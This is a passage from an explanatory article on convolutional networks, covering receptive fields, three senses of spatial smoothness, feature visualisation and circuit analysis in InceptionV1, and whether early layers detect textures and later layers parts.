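# Spatial smoothness in convolutional networks, and why early layers are said to capture textures and later layers parts

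## Feature maps, receptive fields and what spatial smoothness means

A convolutional neural network processes an image by applying small grids of learned weights at every position in it. Such networks drove much of the progress in image recognition during the 2010s. They are commonly described as having internal representations that become spatially smoother from the first layer to the last, with early layers detecting edges and textures and later layers detecting parts of objects. The description of what the layers detect follows a well-known Google Research blog post, *Feature Visualization* (2017), which gives the order for one network as edges, textures, patterns and parts of objects. Teaching material repeats this description. For example, *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, places edges and simple textures in the first layers, and objects or their parts in the last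 convolutional layers.

The claim about spatial smoothness and the claim about textures and parts can be true or false independently. Smoothness describes how a layer's responses vary across space, while "texture" and "part" describe what the layer responds to. A layer could respond very smoothly and detect only fur, or respond unevenly and detect wheels.

People rely on the description of early layers as capturing textures and later layers as capturing parts when they interpret units whose weights they cannot read. First-layer weights can be viewed as a small picture, but deeper weights cannot, so researchers collect or generate images that make a unit respond strongly and guess what those images have in common. In *CSC2515 Lecture 6*, a set of slides for students at the University of Toronto, Grosse warns that this can mislead, because a unit may detect the colour red while the images that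 excite it most all show stop signs. Someone who already expects later layers to detect objects and parts will probably call it a stop-sign detector.

### From an image to a feature map

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, typically 3 pixels high, 3 wide and as deep as its input, which makes 27 weights for a colour image. To apply the filter, the network places it over one patch, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant to get the response at that position. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has a grid of responses covering the image. This operation is called convolution, although most software omits a flip of the filter that the mathematical definition includes. The omission makes no difference to what a network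 can learn.

A filter for a single grey-scale grid might have the three rows 1, 0, −1; 2, 0, −2; and 1, 0, −1. Over a patch of even brightness, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the response is 0. Over a patch with brightness 1 in its left column and 0 in its right column, the response is 4, and over the mirror image it is −4. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that are brighter on the left.

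A learned detector of this kind is a channel, or unit, of its layer, and its feature map is the grid of its responses at all positions. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) uses "feature map" for a layer's whole stack of grids, but the narrower sense of one channel's grid is the one needed for questions about smoothness. "Neuron" sometimes means a channel and sometimes one channel at one position. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article behind Google's blog post, distinguishes the two when it defines what an image should excite.

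Using the same weights at every position greatly reduces the number of weights in a layer. In an example from Grosse's slides, a layer of 40,000 units on a 200-by-200 image, each with its own 10-by-10 filter, has 4 million weights, while a convolutional layer with 100 filters of that size has 10,000. Sharing weights also means that when an object moves in the image, the responses to it move by a corresponding amount in the feature map.

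After the convolution, most networks apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other values unchanged. In the example above, the response of 4 stays the same and the −4 becomes 0, so the next layer receives the same value for an edge that is dark on the left as for no edge. The next layer's filters work on these maps rather than on pixels. If the first layer has 64 channels, a 3-by-3 filter in the second has 576 weights and responds to a particular arrangement of first-layer responses. Depth lets a network detect complicated patterns because each layer combines the previous layer's responses.

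Pooling also shrinks the maps. It merges neighbouring responses by taking their average or, in max-pooling, their largest value. A 2 by 2 pooling window that moves two cells at a time halves the height and width of the map. Neighbouring cells are then further apart, measured in pixels of the original image, and this distance is the layer's stride. (Programmers also use "stride" for the number of cells a filter moves at each step; Araujo and colleagues call the accumulated distance the "effective stride".) A convolution that moves more than one cell at a time also increases the stride.

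### The networks and the datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four networks. AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Its result in the ImageNet competition set off the deep-learning boom. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2015) introduced VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. All its convolutional filters are 3 by 3. InceptionV1 (2014), or GoogLeNet, has 22 layers with weights and applies filters of several sizes side by side. Its main layers are named mixed3a to mixed5b, or 3a to 5b for short. ResNet (2015) adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. These connections allowed its designers to train networks of about 150 layers.

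ImageNet is a collection of photographs labeled by the object they show. The competition version has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. Places is a collection labeled by type of scene, such as a bedroom or a forest path, so a network trained on it is not directly taught about objects.

### How receptive fields grow in VGG-16

The receptive field of a response is the region of the input image that can affect it. VGG-16 suits a worked example because its design is regular. Its convolutional layers form five groups, each followed by a max-pooling layer. Layers are named by group and position, so conv3_2, for example, is the second convolutional layer in the third group.

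The rule for the width of the field is short. Each layer adds its window width minus one, multiplied by the stride of the map it works on. For a chain of layers with window widths k and step sizes s, Araujo and colleagues write the result as a single sum:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

The product in each term is just the stride that has built up before layer l.

The receptive field of a cell in conv1_1 is 3 pixels along each side. At conv1_2 the stride is still 1, so the 3-by-3 filter adds 2 pixels to make 5. The first pooling layer has a window of 2, which adds 1 pixel to make 6 and doubles the stride to 2. Each convolution in the second group then adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, giving 10 at conv2_1 and 14 at conv2_2. The second pooling layer adds 2 pixels to make 16 and raises the stride to 4. The three layers of the third group add 8 pixels each and reach 24, 32 and 40. After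 another pooling layer (44 pixels, stride 8), the fourth group adds 16 at a time to reach 60, 76 and 92. The fourth pooling layer brings the width to 100 and the stride to 16, and the last three convolutions add 32 each to reach 132, 164 and, at conv5_3, 196. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) list the same sizes and strides for every layer in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*.

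Neighbouring cells therefore share most of their input. Two adjacent cells have receptive fields of equal width, offset by one stride, so the fraction they share along that axis is (width − stride) / width. The figures below assume an input image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Stride (pixels) | Cells along one side of the map | Share of the field in common with the next cell |
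|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3 | 1 | 224 | 2/3 (67%) |
| conv2_2 | 14 | 2 | 112 | 12/14 (86%) |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 4 | 56 | 36/40 (90%) |
| conv4_3 | 92 | 8 | 28 | 84/92 (91%) |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 16 | 14 | 180/196 (92%) |

Most of the rise in overlap comes in the first two groups, where it goes from 67% to 86%. It gains only about six percentage points over the rest of the network, because the receptive field and the stride grow at nearly the same rate from there on. To have no pixels in common, two cells in the same row must be 3 cells apart at conv1_1, where the map is 224 cells wide, and 13 cells apart at conv5_3, where the map is only 14 cells wide.

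Neighbouring cells in deeper maps draw on nearly the same pixels, but that doesn't guarantee that these maps are smoother. The overlap makes similar responses possible, and the weights determine whether they occur. When the edge filter from the earlier example moves across a row of pixels that goes from bright to dark, its successive responses are 0, 4, 4, 0. The first two cells share two-thirds of their input, yet their responses differ because the filter responds to the change from bright to dark, which only the second cell's input includes.

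Receptive field figures for other networks depend on the version used. For AlexNet, Yu and colleagues give a final receptive field of 167 pixels and Araujo and colleagues give 195. Using 2 by 2 pooling windows in one calculation and 3 by 3 in the other would produce this 28-pixel gap. For later designs, Araujo and colleagues calculate much larger receptive fields of 483 pixels for a 50-layer ResNet and 1,507 for a 152-layer one, so a cell in the final map can in principle draw on an entire photograph of ordinary input size.

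### The effective receptive field

The pixels in a receptive field do not all affect the output equally. With two layers of 3-wide filters along a single line of pixels, and all weights equal, each output depends on five pixels. The middle pixel reaches the output by three routes, the pixels beside it by two, and the outermost by one. In two dimensions, the centre pixel has nine times as many routes as a corner pixel, and each further layer increases this ratio.

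In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. For a stack of n layers with equal weights, the influence is distributed like a sum of n independent random draws, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the field. The curve's standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12) pixels for filters of width k, so it grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the theoretical field grows in direct proportion to that number. Twenty layers of 3-by-3 filters without pooling have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide, but the formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, so nearly all of the influence comes from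 the middle 15 or so.

The region with a non-negligible influence is the effective receptive field. The derivation covers simple linear networks with equal or random weights, but Luo and colleagues found that the bell shape holds approximately with ReLUs too. They also found that training changes the field's size. In a ResNet with four subsampling steps, trained to label street scenes pixel by pixel, the effective field of the top convolutional layer grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 afterwards. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels across. Subsampling widens the effective field and skip connections narrow it, so the ratio of effective to theoretical size varies between architectures.

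This affects the overlap figures. If the trained ratio of 150 to 505 also held at conv5_3 of VGG-16, the effective field there would be about 58 pixels wide. Neighbouring cells, still 16 pixels apart, would share roughly 72% of it rather than 92%, which is only slightly more than at conv1_1. The calculation is rough, and VGG-16, which has no skip connections, may well have a higher ratio. But it suggests that theoretical receptive fields exaggerate how much more neighbours have in common in deep layers than in shallow ones.

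Simonyan and Zisserman use "effective receptive field" to mean the theoretical receptive field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) does the same, and uses "receptive field" alone for the patch of the previous layer that a unit connects to directly.

### Three meanings of "smoother"

Writers who say that representations become smoother with depth seldom say what it is that becomes smooth. There are three candidates.

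Map smoothness is how little a feature map changes from one position to the next. *Investigating Convolutional Neural Networks using Spatial Orderness* (Ghosh, Gupta and Motani, 2019) studies a version of it, namely whether nearby positions have more similar values than distant ones.

Filter smoothness measures how little a filter's weights change between neighboring positions. A filter with nine equal weights is as smooth as possible and blurs its input, whereas the edge filter above is much less smooth.

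A layer has low deformation sensitivity if its representation changes little when the image is slightly shifted or warped. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) compare this change with the typical difference between unrelated images to test the common belief that pooling keeps the change small.

A separate line of work uses "smooth" in a different sense, applying it to units laid out on an artificial cortical sheet, where neighbours are different detectors rather than different places in the image. This work includes Truong and Hasson's *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity* (2025) and *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026).

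The three properties do not always occur together. For a photograph of a unicycle, a channel in conv5_3 that detects wheels might respond in one cell and give zero in all the others, which makes the map about as rough as possible. Yet if the unicycle moves 3 pixels to the right, less than a fifth of the stride, the same cell may well respond about as strongly as before, in which case the channel's deformation sensitivity will be low. When a map is smooth, sensitivity is usually low too, because a small shift of the image replaces each value with a similar one from a neighbouring cell. Filter smoothness is a property of the weights alone, but smooth filters blur their input and so tend to make the maps they produce smoother.

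### Edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects

An edge is a line along which brightness or colour changes abruptly. A texture is a pattern defined by local statistics that repeat over a region, so one patch of gravel can replace another without anyone noticing, even though no two pebbles match. A semantic part, or part, is a nameable component of an object, such as a wheel, an eye or a leg. The object is the whole thing, such as a car or a cat. "Pattern" is the loosest of the five terms. Google's blog post places it between textures and parts, for arrangements that have more structure than a texture but aren't nameable components of an object.

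In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried to make the categories testable by comparing units with a large set of human labels called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, grouped into colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. There is no group for edges or patterns, so the labels can be used to check only some of the steps from edges to objects. The labels also differ in precision. Annotators outlined parts and objects pixel by pixel, whereas a texture label applies to a whole image. A single pixel can carry several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black", so a unit that responds there might detect an object, a part or a colour. Finding out which requires checking its responses to other images.

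The border between texture and shape is no clearer. Yu and colleagues grouped image patches by their representation in conv4_1 of VGG-16 and described neighbouring patches as similar in "texture or simple shape", with oblique lines and arcs, animal fur, and water in separate regions. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* illustrates layer 4a of GoogLeNet with bookshelves, dog eyes, text, rivets and birds, and describes the layer as showing complex patterns and "even parts of objects". A dog's eye is clearly a part. A bookshelf is an object, but a row of book spines repeats much as a fabric does, so a bookshelf detector could reasonably count as a texture detector. Small dark circles are also ambiguous, since they are simple shapes on a button and pupils on a face. Counts of "texture units" and "part units" therefore depend partly on where the person classifying them draws the line.

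### The three views

On the standard view, each layer combines the detectors in the layer below, so edges are combined into textures, textures into patterns, and patterns into parts of objects. Some researchers argue that later layers still detect textures, but more complex ones over larger regions, and that a unit that seems to respond to a part often responds to the surface that usually covers it. Others question the images used to show what units detect. They argue that part of the apparent progression comes from how these images are made, through the choice of what to excite in the network and the constraints that keep the image free of noise.

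## The view that depth builds parts from textures

The standard view is that texture detectors come in earlier layers than part detectors, and that the network builds the part detectors from the texture detectors. Pictures of what units respond to can support the claim about order, but showing that the network builds one from the other requires evidence from the weights that connect one layer to the next. That evidence came later than the best-known pictures.

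### Projecting a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network much like AlexNet on ImageNet and developed a way to show which details of a photograph activated a given channel. They used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the trained network's operations backwards and is not itself trained. The trained network first processes a photograph. The researcher then chooses one response in one feature map, sets every other response in that layer to zero, and passes the result down towards the pixels. Each step down takes three operations.

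The first operation is unpooling. Max-pooling discards all but the largest value in each window, but the network can record where that value was. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. Suppose a window holds 1, 5, 2 and 0, with the 5 in the top right corner. Pooling passes on the 5, and unpooling later puts the value it receives from the layer above in the top right corner and zeros in the other three cells. The second operation is a ReLU, which keeps the reconstructed maps free of negative numbers, as the original maps were. The third applies the layer's filters in reverse. Each value in the upper map adds a copy of the filter, multiplied by that value, to the map below. A response of 4 from a vertical-edge filter would add a small patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right.

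The final picture looks like a piece of the original photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the response standing out. For each channel they displayed, Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest responses across the ImageNet validation images and showed each projection beside the matching patch of the photograph.

The weights of the first of the network's five convolutional layers can be viewed directly, without projection. In AlexNet's first layer, Zeiler and Fergus found mostly very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, so they reduced the filter width from 11 pixels to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. In layer 2, the projections showed corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Textures appeared in layer 3, where one channel responded to mesh patterns and another to text. Layer 4 showed more class-specific features, such as dog faces and birds'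 legs, and layer 5 showed entire objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs.

So textures appeared in the middle of this network, after two layers of simpler detectors, and were still present in layer 5, which Zeiler and Fergus describe as showing entire objects. The patches that most strongly activated one channel in that layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted a texture they shared, the grass behind the objects.

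Zeiler and Fergus also checked whether the projections matched the right regions of the image. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a pomeranian and recorded the total activity in the layer-5 map that had responded most strongly. The projection for that map showed the dog's face, and the activity fell when the square covered the face. The probability of "pomeranian" fell too, and with the face hidden and a ball still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". This is good evidence that the projection matched the right region. It doesn't show whether the channel responded to the arrangement of eyes and nose or to the fur, since the square hid both.

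A second experiment tests more directly whether the network represents parts. In five frontal photographs of dogs, the researchers masked the same part of the face, such as the left eye, and noted which numbers in a layer's representation rose and which fell. They counted how often the direction of change differed between photographs, so a low score means that hiding that part has a similar effect on each dog. At layer 5 the scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. The eyes therefore seem to have a consistent representation across dogs. The result for the nose is less certain because its margin of error overlaps with that of the random regions. Five dogs are also a small sample.

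They also trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer. With 60 training images per category, accuracy on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects, rose from 24.6% using layer 1 to 65.6% using layer 5. Deeper layers therefore contain more of the information needed to tell objects apart. But detecting a larger number of complicated textures could also raise accuracy, so this result is consistent with the standard view but doesn't favour it over an explanation based on textures.

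The deconvnet is also limited because its switches carry information about the photograph's layout into the picture it produces. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, and therefore without switches.

### Optimising an image from noise

Feature visualisation by optimisation needs no photograph. The researcher chooses an objective, which is a number that the image should make as large as possible, such as the response of one unit. The starting image is random noise. The network computes the objective and its derivative with respect to every pixel, and each pixel then moves a small step in the direction that increases the objective:

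new pixel value = old pixel value + step size × ∂(objective)/∂(pixel)

Repeating this is called gradient ascent. For the vertical-edge filter at a single position, the derivative at each pixel is the filter's weight there. Every step adds a faint copy of the filter to the image, so the noise turns into an edge that is bright on the left. For a deeper unit, the derivatives depend on the current image, so the computer has to recalculate them after each step. Google Research used 2,560 steps for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, with constraints to suppress the noisy patterns that the plain procedure produces.

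The same calculation can start from a photograph and amplify whatever a chosen layer detects in it. Google Research's *Inceptionism* introduced this variant in 2015 and reported that lower layers tend to produce strokes and simple ornament-like patterns.

Photographs that activate a unit can give a misleading impression of what it detects, and an image optimised to activate the unit can correct that impression. In examples from Google Research, the photographs for unit 6 of mixed4a in InceptionV1 suggest baseballs, but the optimised image suggests stripes. Unit 240 seems from photographs to detect animal faces, but the optimised image shows snouts. For unit 453, the photographs suggest clouds and the optimised image suggests fluffiness. In these examples, an apparent object or face detector turns out to detect something simpler, sometimes a part and sometimes a texture.

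The optimised image can also mislead. For unit 143 of the same layer, it contains eyes and downward-curving edges, much like the top of a dog's head, which suggests that the unit detects a part. When Google Research generated several images at once, with a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. The unit mostly detects the texture of fur, and it also responds to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

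### The sequence in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, followed by the "mixed" layers. *Feature Visualization* illustrates five labels with particular layers: edges with conv2d0, textures with mixed3a, patterns with mixed4a, parts with mixed4b and 4c, and objects with mixed4d and 4e. Slides by Vogt from Heidelberg University reproduce these pairings. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) gives a slightly different order, from simple combinations of edges to rich textures and three-dimensional structure, and then to ears, snouts, heads and legs.

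The appendix to the article covers every channel from 3a to 5b, including those in unlabeled layers. The table shows the labels next to the examples that Google Research picked out there.

| Layer | Label in the sequence | Examples or description in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | Textures | Small textures, repeated across the image |
| 3b | none | More complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | Patterns | Bookshelves, dog eyes, text, rivets, birds |
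| 4b | Parts | Architecture, fluffy rope, trees, billiard balls |
| 4c | Parts | Palm trees, wheels, dogs on leashes, houses |
| 4d | Objects | Dog snouts, primates, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| 4e | Objects | Turtle shells, ice cream and bread, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | none | Candles, balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | none | "Mostly nonsensical collages" |

The broad trend is real, since the descriptions of 3a and 3b mention nothing as specific as a wheel or a snout, and such things are easy to find from 4a onwards. The individual labels fit less well. Whole objects such as trees, billiard balls and houses appear in layers labelled "parts", and dog snouts appear in a layer labelled "objects".

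Google Research still found texture detectors in 4e, well beyond 3a. These usually respond to more complex textures, such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower. Later layers seem to add new kinds of detector while keeping texture detectors.

From 4d on, some units respond to several unrelated things. In 4e these things usually look similar. One unit responds to satellite dishes and sombreros, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments, which suggests that it detects a grid of lines rather than a particular object. Unit 55 of 4e is harder to explain this way, since it responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. By 5b the units no longer seem to match meaningful ideas. The sequence therefore describes the middle of InceptionV1 better than its end.

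The sequence also fits poorly with the common shorthand that early layers capture textures, because its earliest layer mainly detects edges and contrast between colours. The five labels omit colour contrast.

### What the first five layers contain

Olah and several colleagues at OpenAI sorted the first 1,056 units of InceptionV1 (layers conv2d0 to mixed3b) into families by hand, using optimised images, photographs and the weights to and from neighbouring layers. According to *Distill*, an article about this work in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, 85% of the units in conv2d0 detect lines or contrasting colours. The line detectors are Gabor filters, whose weights form a few light and dark stripes at a particular angle. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) count 28 of them in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*. That is 44% of the layer's 64 units, which leaves about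 41% for colour-contrast detectors.

The families in conv2d1 again include Gabor filters and colour contrasts, along with low-frequency, colour, multicolour and hatching detectors. The layer also has complex Gabor units, which take input from both an edge filter and its mirror image, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark.

Textures become a major family only in the third layer, conv2d2. Units there detect hatching and other fine or coarse textures, and a handful respond to contrasts such as one texture on the left and another on the right. The first detectors of simple shapes also appear in this layer. About a quarter of its units detect single longer lines, and others detect corners, tiny curves and, in one case, a tiny circle.

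Both groups grow more elaborate in the next two layers. Mixed3a has precursors of fur detectors, but also detectors for curves, triangles, small circles and eyes. It also has high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth areas on the other. This pattern is a useful clue to the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Mixed3b has detectors for parted fur, spirals and the boundaries between objects, as well as crude detectors for small heads. Eyes and heads are parts, but their detectors appear here before the layers that the five labels associate with parts.

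The weights show that the eye detectors in mixed3a combine the small curves and circles of conv2d2. The network therefore builds this part from edges through simple shapes, with no texture stage in between. This supports the idea that deeper detectors combine shallower ones, but not the more specific idea that parts come from textures. VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, has a similar mixture in conv3_1. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes one unit there that responds to a dark grid on a lighter background of any colour, and another that responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. It places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum from texture to shape detectors.

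The families are a human classification, and Olah and his colleagues regarded many of them as categories of convenience. Dey and colleagues partly checked the families in the first two layers. They recorded activations from a million ImageNet images and used independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, to find 16 directions of variation in each layer. They then generated optimised images along each direction. The images showed edges varying in width, angle and light-dark order, as well as four colour contrasts. But the researchers took the list of properties to look for from the hand-made families and judged the images by eye, so the check was not fully independent.

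### From wheels and windows to a car

The clearest evidence that later layers build parts from textures comes from tracing the weights between units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of closely linked units and the weights between them. A small grid of weights, one for each relative position, links two channels in neighbouring layers. If the weight at the top of the grid is positive, a response from the earlier channel just above the current position increases the later channel's response, and if the weight is negative, it reduces it.

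One unit in mixed4c detects cars. Its inputs from mixed4b include detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, and it has high weights for windows at the top of the grid and for wheels at the bottom. An upright car produces strong window and wheel responses where the corresponding weights are high. If the windows and wheels changed places, these responses would no longer line up with the high weights, and the car unit's response would fall.

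This is the best support for the standard view so far, because the weights encode how the parts are arranged. A texture detector that responded to any jumble of glass, rubber and painted metal would not need that layout. But the circuit starts with parts and ends with an object. It doesn't show how the network built the wheel detector, so it provides little evidence about the step from texture to part.

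A circuit for dog heads comes closer to that step. Olah and colleagues describe dog heads as assembled from a texture, fur, and several parts: eyes, snout and tongue. Over three layers, the network keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and right, each inhibiting the other, and then combines them in units that respond to both. Some units in these pathways detect a head with a neck, and their weights favour the head only on the correct side. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have used a much simpler method, responding to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

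These readings of the weights are most secure for the curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues tested these units on artificial curves, rotated photographs to see whether the response passed to the next unit in the family, and set weights by hand that reproduced much of the original behaviour. They acknowledge that several of these tests take far more effort for high-level units. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also appear in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but Olah and colleagues call their evidence for such similarities anecdotal, and it concerns low-level features. They also warn that a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies could have highly correlated responses while detecting different things. This warning applies to any comparison of textures with parts.

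In the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car detector's information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units, since the network can still separate the two signals later as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition would explain some of the units with mixed meanings. It also makes layers harder to label, because a car detector can disappear from the list of channels while the network continues to represent cars.

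### Features spread over several units

Sparse autoencoders are a method for recovering features that superposition has spread across channels. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the first five layers. An autoencoder of this kind takes all the channel responses at one position, x, and approximates them as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

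Each d is a fixed combination of channels, called a feature direction, each f is the strength of that feature at that position, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at or near zero at any one position. Gorton allowed two to eight times as many features as channels, depending on the layer, and trained each autoencoder on 5 billion samples of activations from ImageNet.

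Some units that researchers had been unable to classify became easier to understand. Unit 44 in conv2d1, for example, separated into several features, including brightness gradients at different angles and colour contrast. In mixed3b, Gorton found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit responded to, so the known family of curve units had been incomplete.

Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side, so neither "texture detector" nor "shape detector" fully describes it. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur, both in the same orientation.

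The method can leave some mixtures unresolved. Unit 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a third that still combined both. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with a heavier penalty, the combined feature grew weaker and the single-curve features grew stronger, which suggests that the mixture was partly a failure of the autoencoder. Gorton presents these cases as examples, not as a systematic survey, so we cannot tell from them what proportion of features at each depth are textures.

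Gorton at first expected each feature in InceptionV1 to stay within one of a mixed layer's parallel branches, the one whose filter size suited it best. But none of the features from an autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b lay entirely in the 5-by-5 branch. The feature most concentrated in that branch had about 80% of its weight there, and curve detectors were common among the features concentrated there. In a preliminary experiment on mixed5b, most features were spread more widely across the branches.

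*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extends this work with autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features at a time, where k is fixed. It reports that similar features tend to occupy branches with the same filter size from layer to layer, and that some features are also spread across layers. It cites a preliminary 2024 study of interpretable features and circuits in mixed5b. If that study is right, the collages in 5b result partly from visualising one channel at a time, and the last layer may represent more recognisable things than its channels suggest.

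## Why wider receptive fields and pooling should produce part detectors

The circuits in InceptionV1 show that some later units combine parts in a particular layout, but not why training should produce such units, or why anyone should expect them in other networks. The usual explanation combines facts about convolutional networks with assumptions about images:

1. Receptive fields grow with depth, so later units can respond to larger structures.
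2. Pooling discards the exact position of a feature, so later units tolerate small shifts.
3. Objects consist of parts whose arrangement varies from one image to the next.
4. Training rewards features that help to predict the class.
5. Later units therefore come to detect parts, and they respond evenly across them.

The architecture fixes only the theoretical receptive fields and the pooling layers. Training partly determines how much of its receptive field a unit uses and how much information about position is lost beyond what pooling removes. The claim about parts concerns images, and the claim about training is not about parts, so the conclusion that part detectors should form also requires assuming that parts predict the class better than the alternatives do.

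### Receptive fields

In VGG-16 the theoretical field reaches 196 pixels at conv5_3, enough for a whole dog's head in most photographs. The effective field grows more slowly. Luo and colleagues predict that its size grows with the square root of the number of layers, and that its share of the theoretical field shrinks at the same rate. Their experiments on networks built to test this roughly confirm it, with exponents of 0.56 for the growth and 0.43 for the shrinkage, compared with the predicted 0.5 for both.

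A unit needs a wide receptive field to detect a large part, because it can't respond to pixels outside that field. But a unit with a wide field need not detect parts. It could respond to a nose below two eyes, or it could average the amount of fur over a larger patch and give a more reliable estimate of the texture.

Receptive fields can also be too wide, covering much more than the part a unit is meant to detect. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari tried to use AlexNet's units as part detectors in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016). They found that a layer-5 field covered most of the object, such as most of a cow when the part was its ear. They had to train a separate correction for each unit and part to shrink the field to the part's likely outline.

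### Pooling and position

A feature map shifts along with the image, so a network can tolerate a shift only by combining responses from neighbouring positions, as a pooling layer does.

An ordinary filter can also pool. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, point out that a filter with equal weights averages its neighbourhood, as an average-pooling layer does. They compared the filters of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, before and after training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, training made the filters smoother in layers 2 to 6 but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. On ImageNet, it made them smoother in every layer except the first. These networks therefore learned some of their pooling from the data.

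Tomasini and colleagues distinguish this spatial pooling from channel pooling, which combines different channels. If one channel's filter is a rotated copy of another's, the sum of their responses changes little when the pattern rotates by that angle. They found evidence of both kinds of pooling in trained networks.

Pooling gives incomplete tolerance to shifts because its windows have borders. Suppose non-overlapping windows produce a map with a stride of 16 pixels. A point that moves one pixel to the right usually stays in its window and leaves the map unchanged, but it crosses into the next window from one in 16 starting positions. For simple networks of this kind, Tomasini and colleagues derive that sensitivity to a one-pixel shift is inversely proportional to the stride.

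### An eye detector and a face detector

Tolerance to position can help a network detect an arrangement of parts. Suppose a layer with a stride of 16 pixels has an eye map and a nose map, each with a 1 in the cell where the part is and 0 elsewhere. Max pooling with a 3-by-3 window and a stride of one cell, as in one branch of InceptionV1's mixed layers, then replaces each value with the largest in the surrounding block of nine cells. If an eye moves 16 pixels to the right, its 1 moves to the next cell of the eye map, but the pooled map still has a 1 in the original cell because the eye is still inside that cell's block.

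The face detector is a 5-by-5 filter over the pooled maps. Its weights are 1 on the eye map at each top corner, 1 on the nose map in the middle of the bottom row, and 0 elsewhere. It also adds a constant of −2.5. Two eyes above a nose give 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one eye is missing, the sum is −0.5 and the ReLU turns it into 0. Moving one eye by 16 pixels leaves the response at 0.5, so the detector accepts faces with slightly different proportions. Without the pooling, the same movement would reduce the response to 0. A nose above the eyes gives 0 with or without pooling.

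This works because the eyes are four cells, or 64 pixels, apart, while the pooling tolerates a shift of only one cell. With a 3-by-3 face filter, the two eye weights would be two cells apart. A single eye halfway between them would lie in both blocks, so one eye and a nose would produce the full response. Still wider pooling would make the detector accept eyes and noses in any arrangement, much as a texture detector accepts any arrangement of pebbles. Pooling helps a network detect parts only if the shift it tolerates is small compared with the distances between them.

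### Parts in objects, and what training rewards

Deza, Liao and colleagues tested whether object recognition depends on local structure by shuffling the pixels of CIFAR-10 images (*Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, 2020). Within each experiment, they shuffled every training and test image in the same way, so the shuffle separated neighbouring pixels but destroyed no information. On intact images, VGG11 recognised objects better than fully connected networks with as many weights, but this advantage disappeared when the pixels were fully shuffled.

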